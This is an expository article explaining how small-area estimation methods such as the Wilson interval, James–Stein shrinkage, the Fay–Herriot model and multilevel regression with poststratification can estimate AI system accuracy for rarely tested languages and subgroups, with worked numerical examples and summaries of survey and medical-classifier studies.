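# Judging AI systems on rare groups and cases with the methods of small-area estimation

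## Small groups and the problem of too little data

Small-area estimation is a branch of survey statistics that produces figures for places and groups whose own samples are too small to give a reliable answer. It combines each group's data with evidence from other groups. Government statisticians built the methods to estimate incomes and poverty rates in counties and small towns. People who test AI systems have the same problem when they want to know how well a system works in one language, for one kind of user or in one type of situation, but have only a handful of test cases. A group here means any set of cases that people want to judge together.

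Take an AI system that answers 12 of 20 test questions correctly in a rarely tested language. Its score is 60%. But 20 questions are a small sample of everything that speakers of the language might ask, and another 20 would probably have given a different score. A confidence interval expresses how far off the score could be. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson introduced in 1927, suits samples of this size. With X correct answers out of n, p = X/n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

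(X + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± [z√n / (n + z²)] × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

For 12 out of 20, the centre is 58.4% and the margin is 19.7 points, so the interval runs from about 39% to about 78%. The "95%" means that if the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the system's true accuracy. Coverage is the share of intervals that actually contain it.

Suppose a health service will use the system in this language only if it gets at least 70% of questions right. A system with a true accuracy of 75% would get 12 or fewer right on about one in ten such tests, and a system with a true accuracy of 45% would get 12 or more right on about one in eight. So the result could plausibly come from a system the service should accept or from one that is wrong more often than right. If the same system scores 85% on thousands of questions in English, the test does show that it is very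 probably worse in the rare language, but the gap could be 7 points or 46.

Many published error bars come from a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem (the result that averages of large samples follow a bell curve). For 12 out of 20 it gives a plausible 39% to 81%. For 20 out of 20 it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the system never errs, while Wilson's formula gives 84% to 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the simpler 95% interval contains the true rate and found this coverage erratic. When the true rate is 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 cases but 90.4% with 18. For samples of 40 or fewer they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one with very similar limits. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give much the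 same advice for tests of language models. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracy, and even at 100 questions the simpler 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

A better formula corrects the interval but cannot make it narrow. Estimating an accuracy near 60% to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 questions, and halving that margin takes roughly four times as many.

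### Where small samples come from

Survey texts call a group an "area" or a "domain". Pfeffermann (2013), in *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation*, finds the name of the field somewhat confusing, because "small" refers to the size of the sample in an area rather than the size of the area itself. A city of a million people is a small area if a survey reached only 15 of them. Areas can also be social groups or types of industry, and some have no sample at all.

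National surveys are designed in a way that leaves many groups with too little data. Datta and Ghosh (2012) explain in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* that planners usually aim a survey at a set level of accuracy for a large unit such as a state, and officials then need figures for its counties and smaller divisions from the same data. A random sample of 50,000 households is ample for a country, but on average it includes only five households from a county that has one in 10,000 of the country's households. In the early 1990s, the US Congress required poverty figures at least every two years for states, counties, local jurisdictions and school districts. The existing sources were inadequate because the census went out of date quickly and the national household survey skipped some counties altogether, as the Census Bureau paper *Methods Used for Small Area Poverty and Income Estimates* explains.

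Tests of AI systems also have too little data when evaluators divide the results into small groups. FrontierMath, a benchmark of about 300 hard mathematics problems, has 23 categories, and Bowyer and colleagues point out that some contain fewer than three problems. Sampling real conversations does not help much, because if one in 1,000 is in a given language, a random sample of 20,000 yields about 20 in that language.

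Collecting more data is usually the right solution when a developer can afford it, but often nobody can. Expert labels are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues put the cost of CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at around $2 million. For a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training and testing AI systems, the developer must first find speakers who can write good questions and mark the answers. If one language needs 370 questions, a hundred languages need 37,000, and separate results for medical questions or older users within each language would require still more. Some situations are also so rare that the cases a developer would need do not yet exist.

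### Bias, variance and borrowing

The score of 12 out of 20 is a direct estimate, meaning that it uses only the group's own data. If the 20 questions are a random sample of what speakers ask, the estimate is unbiased, so its errors would average out to zero over many repeated tests. If the person who wrote the questions favoured easy ones, the estimate is biased, and no interval formula will reveal it. Even without bias, the estimate has a large variance, which measures how much it changes from one sample to the next. For a proportion, the sampling variance is p(1 − p)/n, here 0.24/20 = 0.012, and its square root is about 11 percentage points. Because n counts only the group's own questions, testing ten thousand more questions in English would not reduce this variance.

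Another way to estimate the system's accuracy in this language is to ignore the 20 questions and use its record in other rarely tested languages. Suppose it answered 70% of 2,000 questions correctly in those languages. That figure has a standard error of only about one percentage point, but it may be biased as an estimate for this language, which may differ from the others. To compare this estimate with the one from the 20 questions, statisticians use the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. It equals the square of the bias plus the variance.

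The table shows the root mean squared error, in percentage points, of the direct estimate, the 70% figure from other languages, and the point halfway between them. Each entry can be read as a typical error.

| True accuracy in this language | Direct estimate (20 questions) | Figure from other languages | Halfway between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62% | 10.9 | 8.1 | 6.8 |
| 55% | 11.1 | 15.0 | 9.4 |
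| 40% | 11.0 | 30.0 | 16.0 |

In the first row, the figure borrowed from the other languages is off by 8 points but is still more accurate than an unbiased test of 20 questions. The halfway estimate is more accurate than either, even in the second row, where the borrowed figure is off by 15 points and would mislead badly if used alone. Giving each figure half the weight cuts the direct estimate's contribution to the variance to a quarter, and does the same to the borrowed figure's squared bias. In the third row, this language is so unlike the others that borrowing from them makes the estimate worse.

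Ghosh and Rao (1994), in *Small Area Estimation*, say that an estimate "borrows strength" from related areas, which is the standard phrase for this. Shrinkage means pulling the direct estimate towards a steadier figure, which can be an overall average, as here, or a model prediction. A model prediction is the value that a regression fitted to all the groups gives for this group, based on its known features. A weight of one half is arbitrary. In practice, statisticians use the data to set the weight, by comparing the chance error in the direct estimates with how much the groups truly differ.

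Nobody knows which row of the table applies. Twenty answers are too few to measure well how far this particular language departs from the rest, and Pfeffermann considers it usually impossible to assess that bias accurately enough for a single area. But with results for many groups, people can measure how far groups generally depart from the average. This approach gained acceptance through a theory that began with a result in pure mathematical statistics.

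### Stein's result and its first uses

Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, studied how to estimate several unknown means with a small total squared error when each has one noisy measurement of variance 1. The usual estimate of each mean is its own measurement. With one or two means, no other rule has an expected total error that is at least as low for all possible true values and lower for some. Stein proved that with three or more means, there is a rule whose expected total error is lower whatever the true means are, even if the means are unrelated. He had been convinced that the usual procedure could not be beaten, and thanked John Tukey and Herbert Robbins for helping to change his mind.

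Shrinking the measurements helps because chance error spreads them out. With k measurements, the sum of their squares exceeds the sum of the squared true means by about k. When k is large, the measurements as a set are therefore almost certainly too far from zero, and pulling them all back by the same proportion brings the set closer to the truth. *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, published by James and Stein in 1961, gave an explicit formula that multiplies every measurement by 1 − (k − 2)/S, where S is the sum of the squared measurements. The usual estimates have an expected total squared error of k. The James–Stein estimates have an expected error of only 2 in the best case, when all the true means are zero, and this rises towards k as the means move away from zero. Any guess fixed in advance can replace zero, and later versions shrink towards the average of the measurements or towards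 a regression prediction. The guarantee covers only the total error, and Stein noted that the estimates of some individual means must get worse.

Few people used the result at first. Tukey said at a meeting in 1972 that the savings would not exceed ten percent in practical situations. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, responded with an example from baseball. They took 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, and predicted each player's batting average for the rest of the season from those 45 at-bats alone. The early averages ran from .156 to .400. Efron and Morris estimated that chance accounted for about 79% of the variance among them, so they kept only 21% of each player's distance from the overall average of about .265. They did the calculations on a transformed scale, on which every player's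 average has nearly the same sampling variance. On that scale, the total squared error in predicting the rest-of-season figures was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones, a saving of 71%. The shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

Roberto Clemente was among the other three. Efron and Morris had included him because an unusually good hitter would be a hard test of the method. He started at .400, the formula shrank him to .290, and he hit .346 from then on, so his early average was too high by almost as much as the formula's estimate was too low. The formula did better for Thurman Munson, who started at .178, was raised to .244, and went on to hit .316. Anyone who followed baseball would have rated Clemente higher than .290 because of his earlier seasons, but the formula used only the 45 at-bats and the other players' results.

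Robert Fay and Roger Herriot added outside knowledge of that kind in 1979, in work that Datta and Ghosh regard as the pioneering extension of Stein's ideas to small areas. They wanted to estimate income in places with fewer than 1,000 people. The 1970 census had asked only a sample of households about income, so the direct estimates for such places were noisy. The alternative was to use the average for the surrounding county. Fay and Herriot shrank each place's direct estimate towards a regression prediction for that place, by an amount that depended on how noisy the direct estimate was. The resulting estimates had a smaller average error than either the direct estimates or the county averages. The Census Bureau adopted the new estimates as the basis for its updated income figures in the General Revenue Sharing programme, through which the federal government distributed money to local governments.

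### Accuracy for a group and confidence in one answer

An AI system's accuracy for a group does not help identify which of its answers are right, just as a batting average does not help identify which at-bats will produce a hit. A health service deciding whether to offer the system in a rare language needs to know its accuracy in that language, which testers estimate from marked answers. But a nurse reading a single answer that nobody has marked needs a reason to trust or doubt that answer. For this purpose, many systems can give each answer a confidence score, a stated probability that the answer is right.

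An accurate system can still have unreliable confidence scores, and a less accurate one can have useful scores. A system that is right 90% of the time can be dangerous if it assigns 99% confidence to its mistakes. Even at 60% accuracy, a system may still be usable if its wrong answers get low scores and a person checks those answers.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Testers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Suppose the system gave ten of its 20 answers with 90% confidence and got seven right, and gave the other ten with 60% confidence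 and got five right, for the same total of 12 out of 20. The gaps are 20 and 10 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 points. A low error does not by itself make the confidence scores useful. If the system had given all 20 answers with 60% confidence, its expected calibration error would be zero, but the scores would not help the nurse find the eight wrong answers.

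Average confidence can replace marking as an estimate of a group's accuracy only if the scores are well calibrated, at least on average, within that group. In this example the average confidence is 75% and the accuracy is 60%. Checking calibration requires marked answers from the group, which are scarce. Seven right out of ten has a 95% Wilson interval from 40% to 89%. Chance alone also produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. On a test with these two bins, a perfectly calibrated system would show a calibration error of exactly zero only about one time in ten.

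## Combining a group's own results with a prediction from other groups

A tester with too few marked answers in one language often has results from many other languages. The standard way to use them is the Fay–Herriot model, which gives each group a weighted average of its direct estimate and a prediction from a regression. The tester first defines the groups and the figure to estimate, and computes a direct estimate and its sampling variance for each group. The tester then chooses features that describe the groups and fits a regression to all the groups. Finally, the tester estimates how much the true accuracies differ from the regression's predictions, and combines each group's direct estimate with its prediction.

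### Defining the groups and the target

A system's accuracy in a language can mean its accuracy on a fixed benchmark or on the questions that speakers actually ask. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) starts from a complete list of cases, such as every question in a benchmark or every conversation a system handled in some period. The goal is to estimate the average grade over all of a group's cases on the list when the tester grades only a random sample of them. If some cases were more likely to be selected than others, the direct estimate has to give them less weight.

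Groups that are too coarse hide the differences people want to know about. Suppose a system gets 85% of questions right in Swahili and 45% in Wolof. If seven of every eight test questions are in Swahili, the combined score is 80%, which would mislead anyone planning to use the system in Wolof.

Groups that are too fine have very little data. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2022 survey of antenatal care in Kenya. The median sample was 218 women for the 47 counties but only 29 for their 300 subdivisions, and six subdivisions were not sampled at all. More than 60% of the subdivisions had 95% intervals wider than 24 percentage points, the width of the widest county interval. *The Two Cultures for Prevalence Mapping* (Fuglstad, Li and Wakefield, 2021) analyses a Nigerian vaccination survey that had no observations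 in 144 of the 774 local government areas.

The decision being made usually determines how broad the groups should be. A health service that will approve the system language by language needs a figure for each language, even if figures for language families would be more precise. For datasets without categories, *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) used a clustering algorithm to group questions with similar text, and merged the smallest clusters.

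When small groups belong to larger ones, the tester can use both levels. Kawano and colleagues had 34 task types from five benchmarks, and their model included one term for the benchmark and another for the task type. The estimate for a task type with few marked answers then draws most on other types in the same benchmark. The data determine how much each level matters. If the benchmarks differ no more than the features predict, the benchmark term shrinks to almost nothing.

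### Direct estimates and group features

In the running example of 12 correct answers out of 20, the direct estimate is 60% and its sampling variance, D, is 0.012. The formula for D, p(1 − p)/n, is right if the tester drew each question independently. But suppose the 20 questions cover four documents, with five questions on each. A system that misreads one document may get all five of its questions wrong, so the score varies more from sample to sample than the formula implies. Gao and Wakefield (2022), in *A spatial variance-smoothing area level model for small area estimation*, describe a common correction, which multiplies p(1 − p)/n by the design effect, the ratio of the variance under the actual sampling method to the variance under simple random sampling. A design effect of 1.5 would raise D from 0.012 to 0.018.

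The regression needs features that the tester knows for every group. For a language, they could include the amount of text available online, the writing system, an older model's accuracy and the system's average confidence in its answers. Fogliato and colleagues, who were estimating the accuracy of several language models at once, checked which features mattered by refitting their regression with one set left out at a time. The error rose most when they left out the models' identities or their confidence scores. Leaving out numerical summaries of the questions' text made little difference.

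A feature that helps predict single answers may be of little use for predicting group averages. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on their 34 task types using answers from two earlier models, a small general-purpose model and one specialized in mathematics. The two models' answers predicted about equally well whether phi-4 would get a particular question right, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.31. But the general model's average scores by task type improved the estimates far more than the specialist's did. The specialist did well on mathematics and poorly on following instructions, so its averages gave a distorted picture of phi-4's strengths.

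### Fitting the regression

For group i, let yᵢ be the direct estimate, θᵢ the true accuracy and xᵢ the list of features. The Fay–Herriot model is

yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ has variance Dᵢ

θᵢ = xᵢ′β + vᵢ, where vᵢ has variance A

The term eᵢ is the chance error from testing on a sample. The model prediction is xᵢ′β, where β is a list of coefficients shared by all groups. Two languages with the same features can still differ in accuracy, so vᵢ allows each to depart from the prediction, and the between-group variance A measures how large these departures usually are. The standard model treats both kinds of error as independent and normally distributed, every Dᵢ as known, and A as the same for all groups. Kawano and colleagues note that errors in these assumptions matter most for the smallest groups, because those groups borrow the most from other groups and the normal approximation is worst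 for them.

The tester estimates β by weighted least squares, giving each group a weight of 1/(A + Dᵢ). If A is 0.004, a language with 240 correct answers out of 400 has about 3.5 times the weight of the language with 12 out of 20. The ratio is smaller than the 20-fold difference in sample size because even a language whose accuracy the tester knew exactly could lie some way from the regression line. Suppose the fitted regression predicts 75% for the language in the running example.

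The regression need not be linear. Fogliato and colleagues used boosted decision trees, which add up many small decision trees. *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation* (Rao and Rao, 2026) reviews versions with random forests, which need a large number of groups. A flexible method can fit the chance errors in the direct estimates, which makes its predictions look more accurate than they are. To guard against this, Fogliato and colleagues fitted the regression on half of the data, measured its errors on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

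### Estimating A

The variance of true accuracies around their predictions, A, has to be estimated because the true accuracies are unknown. The gap between a direct estimate and its prediction includes both the true accuracy's departure from the prediction and the chance error, which has variance D, so the squared gap should average about A + D. Subtracting D gives an estimate of A. For example, if 40 languages have 20 questions each, the squared gaps average 0.016, and the sampling variances average 0.012, the estimate of A is 0.004. Its square root is 0.063, so a typical language's true accuracy is about 6 percentage points from its prediction.

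Fogliato and colleagues used this simple subtraction. Fay and Herriot used a refinement in which noisy groups have less influence. With m groups and p regression coefficients, they looked for the value of A that solves

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ′β)² / (A + Dᵢ) = m − p

Since β also depends on A, the software updates each in turn until both converge. Unlike maximum likelihood, the main alternative, this method does not assume normally distributed errors. Rao and Molina's *Small Area Estimation Methods, Applications and Practical Demonstration* notes that maximum likelihood estimates still approach the right values as the number of groups grows, even when the errors are not normal.

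### Combining the two figures

The estimate for each group is

w × direct estimate + (1 − w) × model prediction, with w = A/(A + D)

For 12 correct out of 20, w = 0.004/0.016 = 0.25, and the estimate is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 75% = 71%. If the system had answered 240 of 400 correctly, D would be 0.0006, w would be 0.87 and the estimate would be 62%. This is partial pooling, since how far each group's estimate moves toward the prediction depends on the data. If β and A are correct, the mean squared error of the estimate is w × D. The table gives its square root, the typical error in percentage points, for four tests with a score of 60%.

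| Test result | D | w | Estimate | Typical error | Typical error of the direct estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 0.048 | 0.08 | 74% | 6.1 | 21.9 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.012 | 0.25 | 71% | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| 36 of 60 | 0.004 | 0.50 | 68% | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 240 of 400 | 0.0006 | 0.87 | 62% | 2.3 | 2.4 |

At 60 questions, the group's own result and the prediction have equal weight. In this example the prediction counts as much as 60 marked answers, so w is n/(n + 60). Putting it this way helps explain the method to someone who has to rely on the result. The health service that requires 70% accuracy would see an estimate of 71% for the language with 20 questions, but three quarters of the weight in that estimate is on the prediction. The typical error is 5.5 points, so the true accuracy could easily be above or below 70%.

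The features affect w through A. Rao and Molina give the values of A that Fay and Herriot obtained for small places in Nebraska with different sets of features. Fay and Herriot used the logarithm of income, and D was about 0.045 for a place of 200 people. With average income in the surrounding county as the only feature, A was 0.065, so the place's own data had a weight of 0.59. Adding income from tax returns reduced A to 0.019 and the weight to 0.30. Adding housing values as well reduced the estimate of A to zero.

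If the estimate of A is zero, w is also zero, and every group gets exactly its prediction. *Guidelines to Small Area Estimation for Poverty Mapping* (Corral, Molina and colleagues, 2022) warns that this happens however large a group's own sample is. The estimate can be zero even when the predictions are imperfect. When the direct estimates happen to lie closer to the predictions than chance error alone would usually put them, the subtraction gives a negative number, and the software replaces it with zero. Suppose the true A is 0.004 and every group has a D of 0.012. Even if the regression is exactly right, the subtraction gives zero or less about one time in eight with 40 groups, and about one time in three with ten.

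In the running example, an A of zero would put the language with 400 questions at 75%, even though its own score of 60% has a standard error of only 2.4 points. A gap of six standard errors is strong evidence that A is not zero, so the tester should check for groups this far from their predictions before accepting an estimate of zero. Rao and Rao don't recommend a single estimator, but they point out that adjusted maximum likelihood always gives a positive A.

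### When every answer is right

Suppose the prediction for another language is 75% and the system answers all 10 questions correctly. The formula p(1 − p)/n then gives a sampling variance D of zero, so w = A/(A + 0) = 1. The estimate is 100%, with no shrinkage toward the prediction, even though the group has only ten questions. With 9 of 10 correct, D is 0.009, w is 0.31 and the estimate is 80%, so one more correct answer raises the estimate by 20 points. The zero variance also affects the regression, where the group with the perfect score has more than three times the weight of the group with one mistake.

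Less extreme scores cause a milder form of the problem. A group that does unusually well by luck gets a smaller D than it should, so the formula shrinks its score too little.

Smoothing the variances fixes this. In its simplest form, the tester replaces the group's own score in the variance formula with the model prediction. For ten questions, D is then 0.75 × 0.25/10 = 0.019 whatever the score, and w is 0.18. The estimate is 79% for 10 correct answers and 78% for 9. In the original example of 12 out of 20, smoothing lowers D from 0.012 to 0.009 and the estimate from 71.3% to 70.5%.

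Survey statisticians often get smoothed variances from a second regression, called a generalized variance function, which predicts each group's sampling variance from its sample size and other features. Gao and Wakefield describe a version that uses the model prediction and the sample size. Statisticians usually smooth the variances of all groups, but *A Two-Stage Bayesian Small Area Estimation Approach for Proportions* (2023) replaces only those of groups with a direct estimate of 0% or 100%. Corral and colleagues mention a cruder solution, which leaves these groups out of the regression and uses its predictions as their estimates, so a group's ten correct answers would have no effect on its estimate.

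Ratings on a scale are harder to handle because their average does not determine their variance, unlike with right-or-wrong answers. *Sampling distributions for complex design variance estimators in a Fay-Herriot model* (2026) finds generally no clear choice of variance function for such averages. Another option is the formula that Tamae and Kubokawa (2018) derive in *Small Area Predictors with Dual Shrinkage of Means and Variances*. It pulls each group's estimated variance towards a common value, more strongly for smaller groups, and also pulls the direct estimate towards the prediction.

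Smoothed variances are still estimates, so if the tester treats them as exact, the calculated mean squared error tends to be too low, as *Design-based composite estimation of small proportions in small domains* (2022) points out. Gao and Wakefield avoid this by estimating the accuracies and the variances together in one Bayesian model.

### Models for individual answers

The Fay–Herriot model uses one summary figure per group. A unit-level model uses each answer separately, which helps when the tester knows something about each question. Battese, Harter and Fuller introduced the standard version in 1988 to estimate the area under corn and soybeans in 12 Iowa counties. They had ground reports from only 37 segments of land, but satellite images covered the counties completely. For answer j in group i, the model is

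yᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ′β + vᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here vᵢ has variance A and is shared by all answers in the group, and eᵢⱼ has variance σ² and is specific to one answer. The group's own data get weight A/(A + σ²/n), which is the earlier formula with σ²/n in place of D.

The model can correct for an unlucky draw of questions. Suppose that earlier AI systems answered 55% of the 20 test questions correctly, but 65% of all the questions in the full list for this language, so the test questions were harder than the full list. If each extra 10 points in the earlier systems' accuracy goes with 6 extra points for the system under test, the correction raises the direct estimate from 60% to 66%. The model then combines this adjusted estimate with the prediction.

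To make the correction, the tester needs the features of every test question and the averages of those features over the full list. Unit-level models also estimate their coefficients from many answers instead of one figure per group, which Corral and colleagues count as a major advantage. But the basic version ignores sampling weights, so its estimates can stay wrong even in large groups if the sample over-represents some kinds of question. A compromise is to adjust each direct estimate for question difficulty, then use the adjusted estimates in a Fay–Herriot model. Kawano and colleagues do this for AI tests, and Rao and Rao cite a comparison in which this approach was about as accurate as a unit-level model that accounts for the weights.

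The model of Battese, Harter and Fuller suits measurements such as crop areas, but answers are usually right or wrong. The beta-binomial model works directly with the number of correct answers, X out of n. It assumes that the true accuracies of groups with the same prediction μ follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with mean μ. The estimate is

(X + Mμ)/(n + M)

The prediction counts as M additional answers, of which a share μ are correct. To match A = 0.004 at a prediction of 75%, M has to be about 46. The earlier calculation gave 60 answers because it used the variance at the observed 60% instead of the predicted 75%. The estimate is (12 + 34.5)/66 = 70% for a group with 12 of 20 correct, and 79% for one with 10 of 10. The tester doesn't have to estimate a separate sampling variance, so the method also works with a perfect score. The model suits small random samples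 when the only features are at the group level. If the sample has weights or clusters, the tester has to replace n with an effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would give the same precision.

A multilevel logistic model can be used when each answer is marked right or wrong and each question has its own features. It is a regression for the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), with a term vᵢ for each group. Its predictions lie between 0% and 100%, whereas Corral and colleagues warn that an ordinary Fay–Herriot model can produce negative poverty rates. It can also include several groupings at once, such as language, topic and type of user, so that an estimate for medical questions in a rare language draws on other questions in that language and on medical questions in other languages. However, there is no simple formula for the weight, so it is harder to see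 how much of an estimate comes from the group's own answers.

### Reweighting to match real use

A test often contains a different mix of cases from real use, and poststratification corrects for the difference. The tester divides the cases into cells, estimates the accuracy in each cell, and averages these estimates, weighting each cell by its share of real use. In the running example, suppose 14 of the 20 questions are about everyday matters and 6 are medical, but users of the health service ask equal numbers of each.

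| Kind of question | Correct in the test | Raw accuracy | Multilevel estimate | Share of the test | Share of real use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday | 10 of 14 | 71% | 78% | 70% | 50% |
| Medical | 2 of 6 | 33% | 57% | 30% | 50% |

Reweighting the raw figures gives 0.5 × 71% + 0.5 × 33% = 52%. But that puts half the weight on six medical questions, so the result is even noisier than the original score. Multilevel regression with poststratification first uses a multilevel model to make the estimate in each cell less noisy, and then reweights. Suppose the model gives the estimates of 78% and 57% in the table. They average 72% with the mix in the test, above the health service's threshold, but 67.5% with the mix in real use, below it.

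*Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) traces this combination to Gelman and Little, who set it out in 1997 using a hierarchical logistic regression that estimates from the data how much to pool. It is the natural choice when the test has the wrong mix of cases and the tester knows the right one. For an AI system, the share of each kind of question could come from usage logs, where the questions must be sorted but the answers need not be marked. Reweighting will not help if the medical questions in the test are easier than the ones users ask, because it does not correct the estimate for medical questions itself.

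### Plugging in A or averaging over it

The calculations so far took A to be exactly 0.004, but in practice we have to estimate A from a limited number of groups. With 40 languages of 20 questions each, the standard error would be about 0.0036, almost as large as the estimate itself. Empirical Bayes methods estimate A and β from the data, then compute the weights as if these estimates were the true values. Rao and Rao describe formulas for correcting the error figures afterwards by adding terms for the uncertainty in A and β.

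Full Bayesian methods start with a prior distribution for A and β, which expresses what values are plausible before seeing the results. They then update it with the data and average the group's estimate over all the values that remain plausible. For simplicity, suppose the data leave two equally likely values of A, 0.001 and 0.010. For the language with 12 correct answers out of 20, the first gives an estimate of 74% and the second 68%. Their average is 71%, the same as before, but the typical error rises from 5.5 to 6.3 points because it now includes the difference between the two estimates. The resulting intervals are generally better calibrated than those from plugging in a single value, according to *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026). Averaging also avoids the problem of a zero A, since some plausible values are always positive, so the group's own data keep some weight.

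Fuglstad and colleagues observe that survey statisticians have favoured empirical Bayes more than other statisticians, partly because it needs no prior for A and partly because it used to be much easier to compute. Computation is no longer a serious obstacle for models of this size, but the prior still matters when there are few groups. With several hundred languages, the data largely determine A, and the two approaches give similar estimates. With a dozen, a prior that favours small values of A can pull every language's estimate close to its prediction, so the tester should refit the model with another reasonable prior and report any estimate that changes much.

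## How much accuracy borrowing gains when a group has some data

Suppose the prediction for a group is as accurate as a direct estimate from M marked answers, and the group has n marked answers of its own. Then w is n/(n + M), and borrowing cuts the direct estimate's mean squared error by a fraction M/(n + M), provided that β and A are right.

| Marked answers from the group | Prediction worth 5 answers | Worth 20 | Worth 60 |
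| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 33% | 67% | 86% |
| 20 | 20% | 50% | 75% |
| 50 | 9% | 29% | 55% |
| 200 | 2% | 9% | 23% |

The running example assumed a prediction worth 60 answers, which the tests on AI systems below suggest is generous. To measure the gain from borrowing in practice, researchers usually start from a dataset so large that they can treat each group's average as its true value. They draw small samples from it, apply several methods to each sample, and compare the errors.

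### Tests on surveys

A national poll of 1,500 people averages only 30 respondents per US state, so political scientists hoped that multilevel regression with poststratification would give them usable estimates of opinion in each state. Early tests were encouraging but covered few issues. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, tried the method on 89 opinion items with samples of ordinary size and found that its accuracy varied widely. It did well when state-level predictors, such as the presidential vote, were closely related to opinion on the item, and when opinion differed substantially between states. They warned that these conditions will not always hold, and were less optimistic than earlier researchers about using the method with ordinary national polls.

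A made-up example shows why the predictors matter so much. Suppose true support for a policy has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across states, and each state has 30 respondents. The direct estimates are typically off by about 9 points. With a predictor that explains 80% of the variance between states, the combined estimates are off by 2.6 points. With one that explains only 10%, they are off by 4.8 points. That is still much better than the direct estimates, but giving every state the national average would be off by only 6 points. So the weak predictor reduces the errors, but we still learn little about which states differ from the rest.

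The gain can be large under good conditions. In a 2026 comparison on a Korean media survey, partial pooling with 100 respondents was as accurate as direct estimation with about 384.

Checking poverty estimates is harder because censuses rarely record income. The Mexican and Brazilian censuses do record what households earn from work, so researchers can calculate a poverty rate for every municipality. Dang, Do and colleagues (2025), in the conference draft *Evaluating alternative approaches to small area estimation of poverty*, drew simulated surveys from five rounds of these censuses. They compared predictions from regression alone with estimates that also used the survey households in each municipality. Adding the local households made the estimates more accurate in Mexico but hardly mattered in Brazil, and with the 2010 Brazilian data the regression predictions alone were slightly better.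 Dang and colleagues attribute the difference to A in the Fay–Herriot model, which was larger in Mexico because municipalities there departed further from their predictions, so local data improved the estimates more.

Leaving out features of individual households, and keeping only those of villages and municipalities, barely changed the results. The rank correlation fell by 0.002, to 0.954, in Mexico and by 0.004, to 0.965, in Brazil. Village-level features were most useful when the survey was small or missed some kinds of household. Fay–Herriot models, which used only municipality-level features, lost the most accuracy in those conditions, especially without variance smoothing. Someone testing an AI system with few answers per language might therefore do better with features for each topic within a language than with features for the language alone.

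How the survey weights were handled, a seemingly minor choice, sometimes mattered more than which model was used. Mexico's population is very unevenly spread across municipalities. When Dang and colleagues fitted household-level models with the raw weights, a few heavily weighted municipalities dominated the regression, and chance errors in those places made the predictions worse elsewhere. Rescaling the weights fixed much of the problem, and they think that different handling of weights explains much of the disagreement in earlier comparisons of methods.

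### The first tests on AI systems

Medical classifiers were an early application. Developers need to know whether a classifier works for, say, older women of a particular ethnic group, but a validation study may include only a few dozen of them. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) fitted a regression that predicted the distribution of a classifier's risk scores from patients' demographic groups, their health measurements and whether they really had the condition. They then simulated scores from the regression and used them to calculate measures such as the false positive rate for each group.

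They tested this on a simulated population of five million people, with six versions of a classifier that predicted heart disease risk. In each version, at least one of their regressions was more accurate than the direct estimates, and the improvement was largest for the smallest groups. They found a similar pattern with samples of 5,000 from a large set of hospital records on patients with diabetes.

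But the wrong regression could make estimates worse. In two versions of the simulation, the effect of age on the classifier's scores depended on race, while a simple regression added up separate effects for the two. Its estimates of how well the classifier ranked patients by risk had much larger errors than the direct estimates, even for some of the larger groups. A regression with many interactions handled these cases but did worse than the simple one when the true pattern was simple.

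*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used the same hospital records to study groups defined by race, age and sex together. Such groups become small quickly. One sample of 5,000 patients had 2,689 women, of whom 620 were in the oldest age band, and only six of those were Hispanic. Of the 32 groups, eight had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

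Herlihy and colleagues' regression has a term for each race, age band and sex, another for each of the 32 combinations, and a penalty on large coefficients. With no penalty, the combination terms reproduce the direct estimates exactly, and with a very large penalty every group gets the same average. The size of the penalty controls how much the groups borrow, and they chose it by checking predictions on data left out of the fit. If older Hispanic women differ from the rest only in the ways that older people, Hispanic people and women generally do, the race, age and sex terms can capture those differences using the other groups' data.

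They drew 20 samples and treated the full set of about 74,000 hospital admissions as the truth. Across six measures of performance, their structured regression was substantially more accurate than direct estimation, and the improvement was greatest in groups of 25 or fewer. It also did better than the method of Miller and colleagues. But two simpler methods, a version of the James–Stein estimator and empirical Bayes without features, did about as well overall. Both only shrink each group's result toward a common average, so most of the gain in these data seems to have come from shrinkage itself, and relatively little from using each group's race, age, sex and medical history. Structured regression tended to be best for the small groups, and unlike the two simpler methods it came with confidence intervals.

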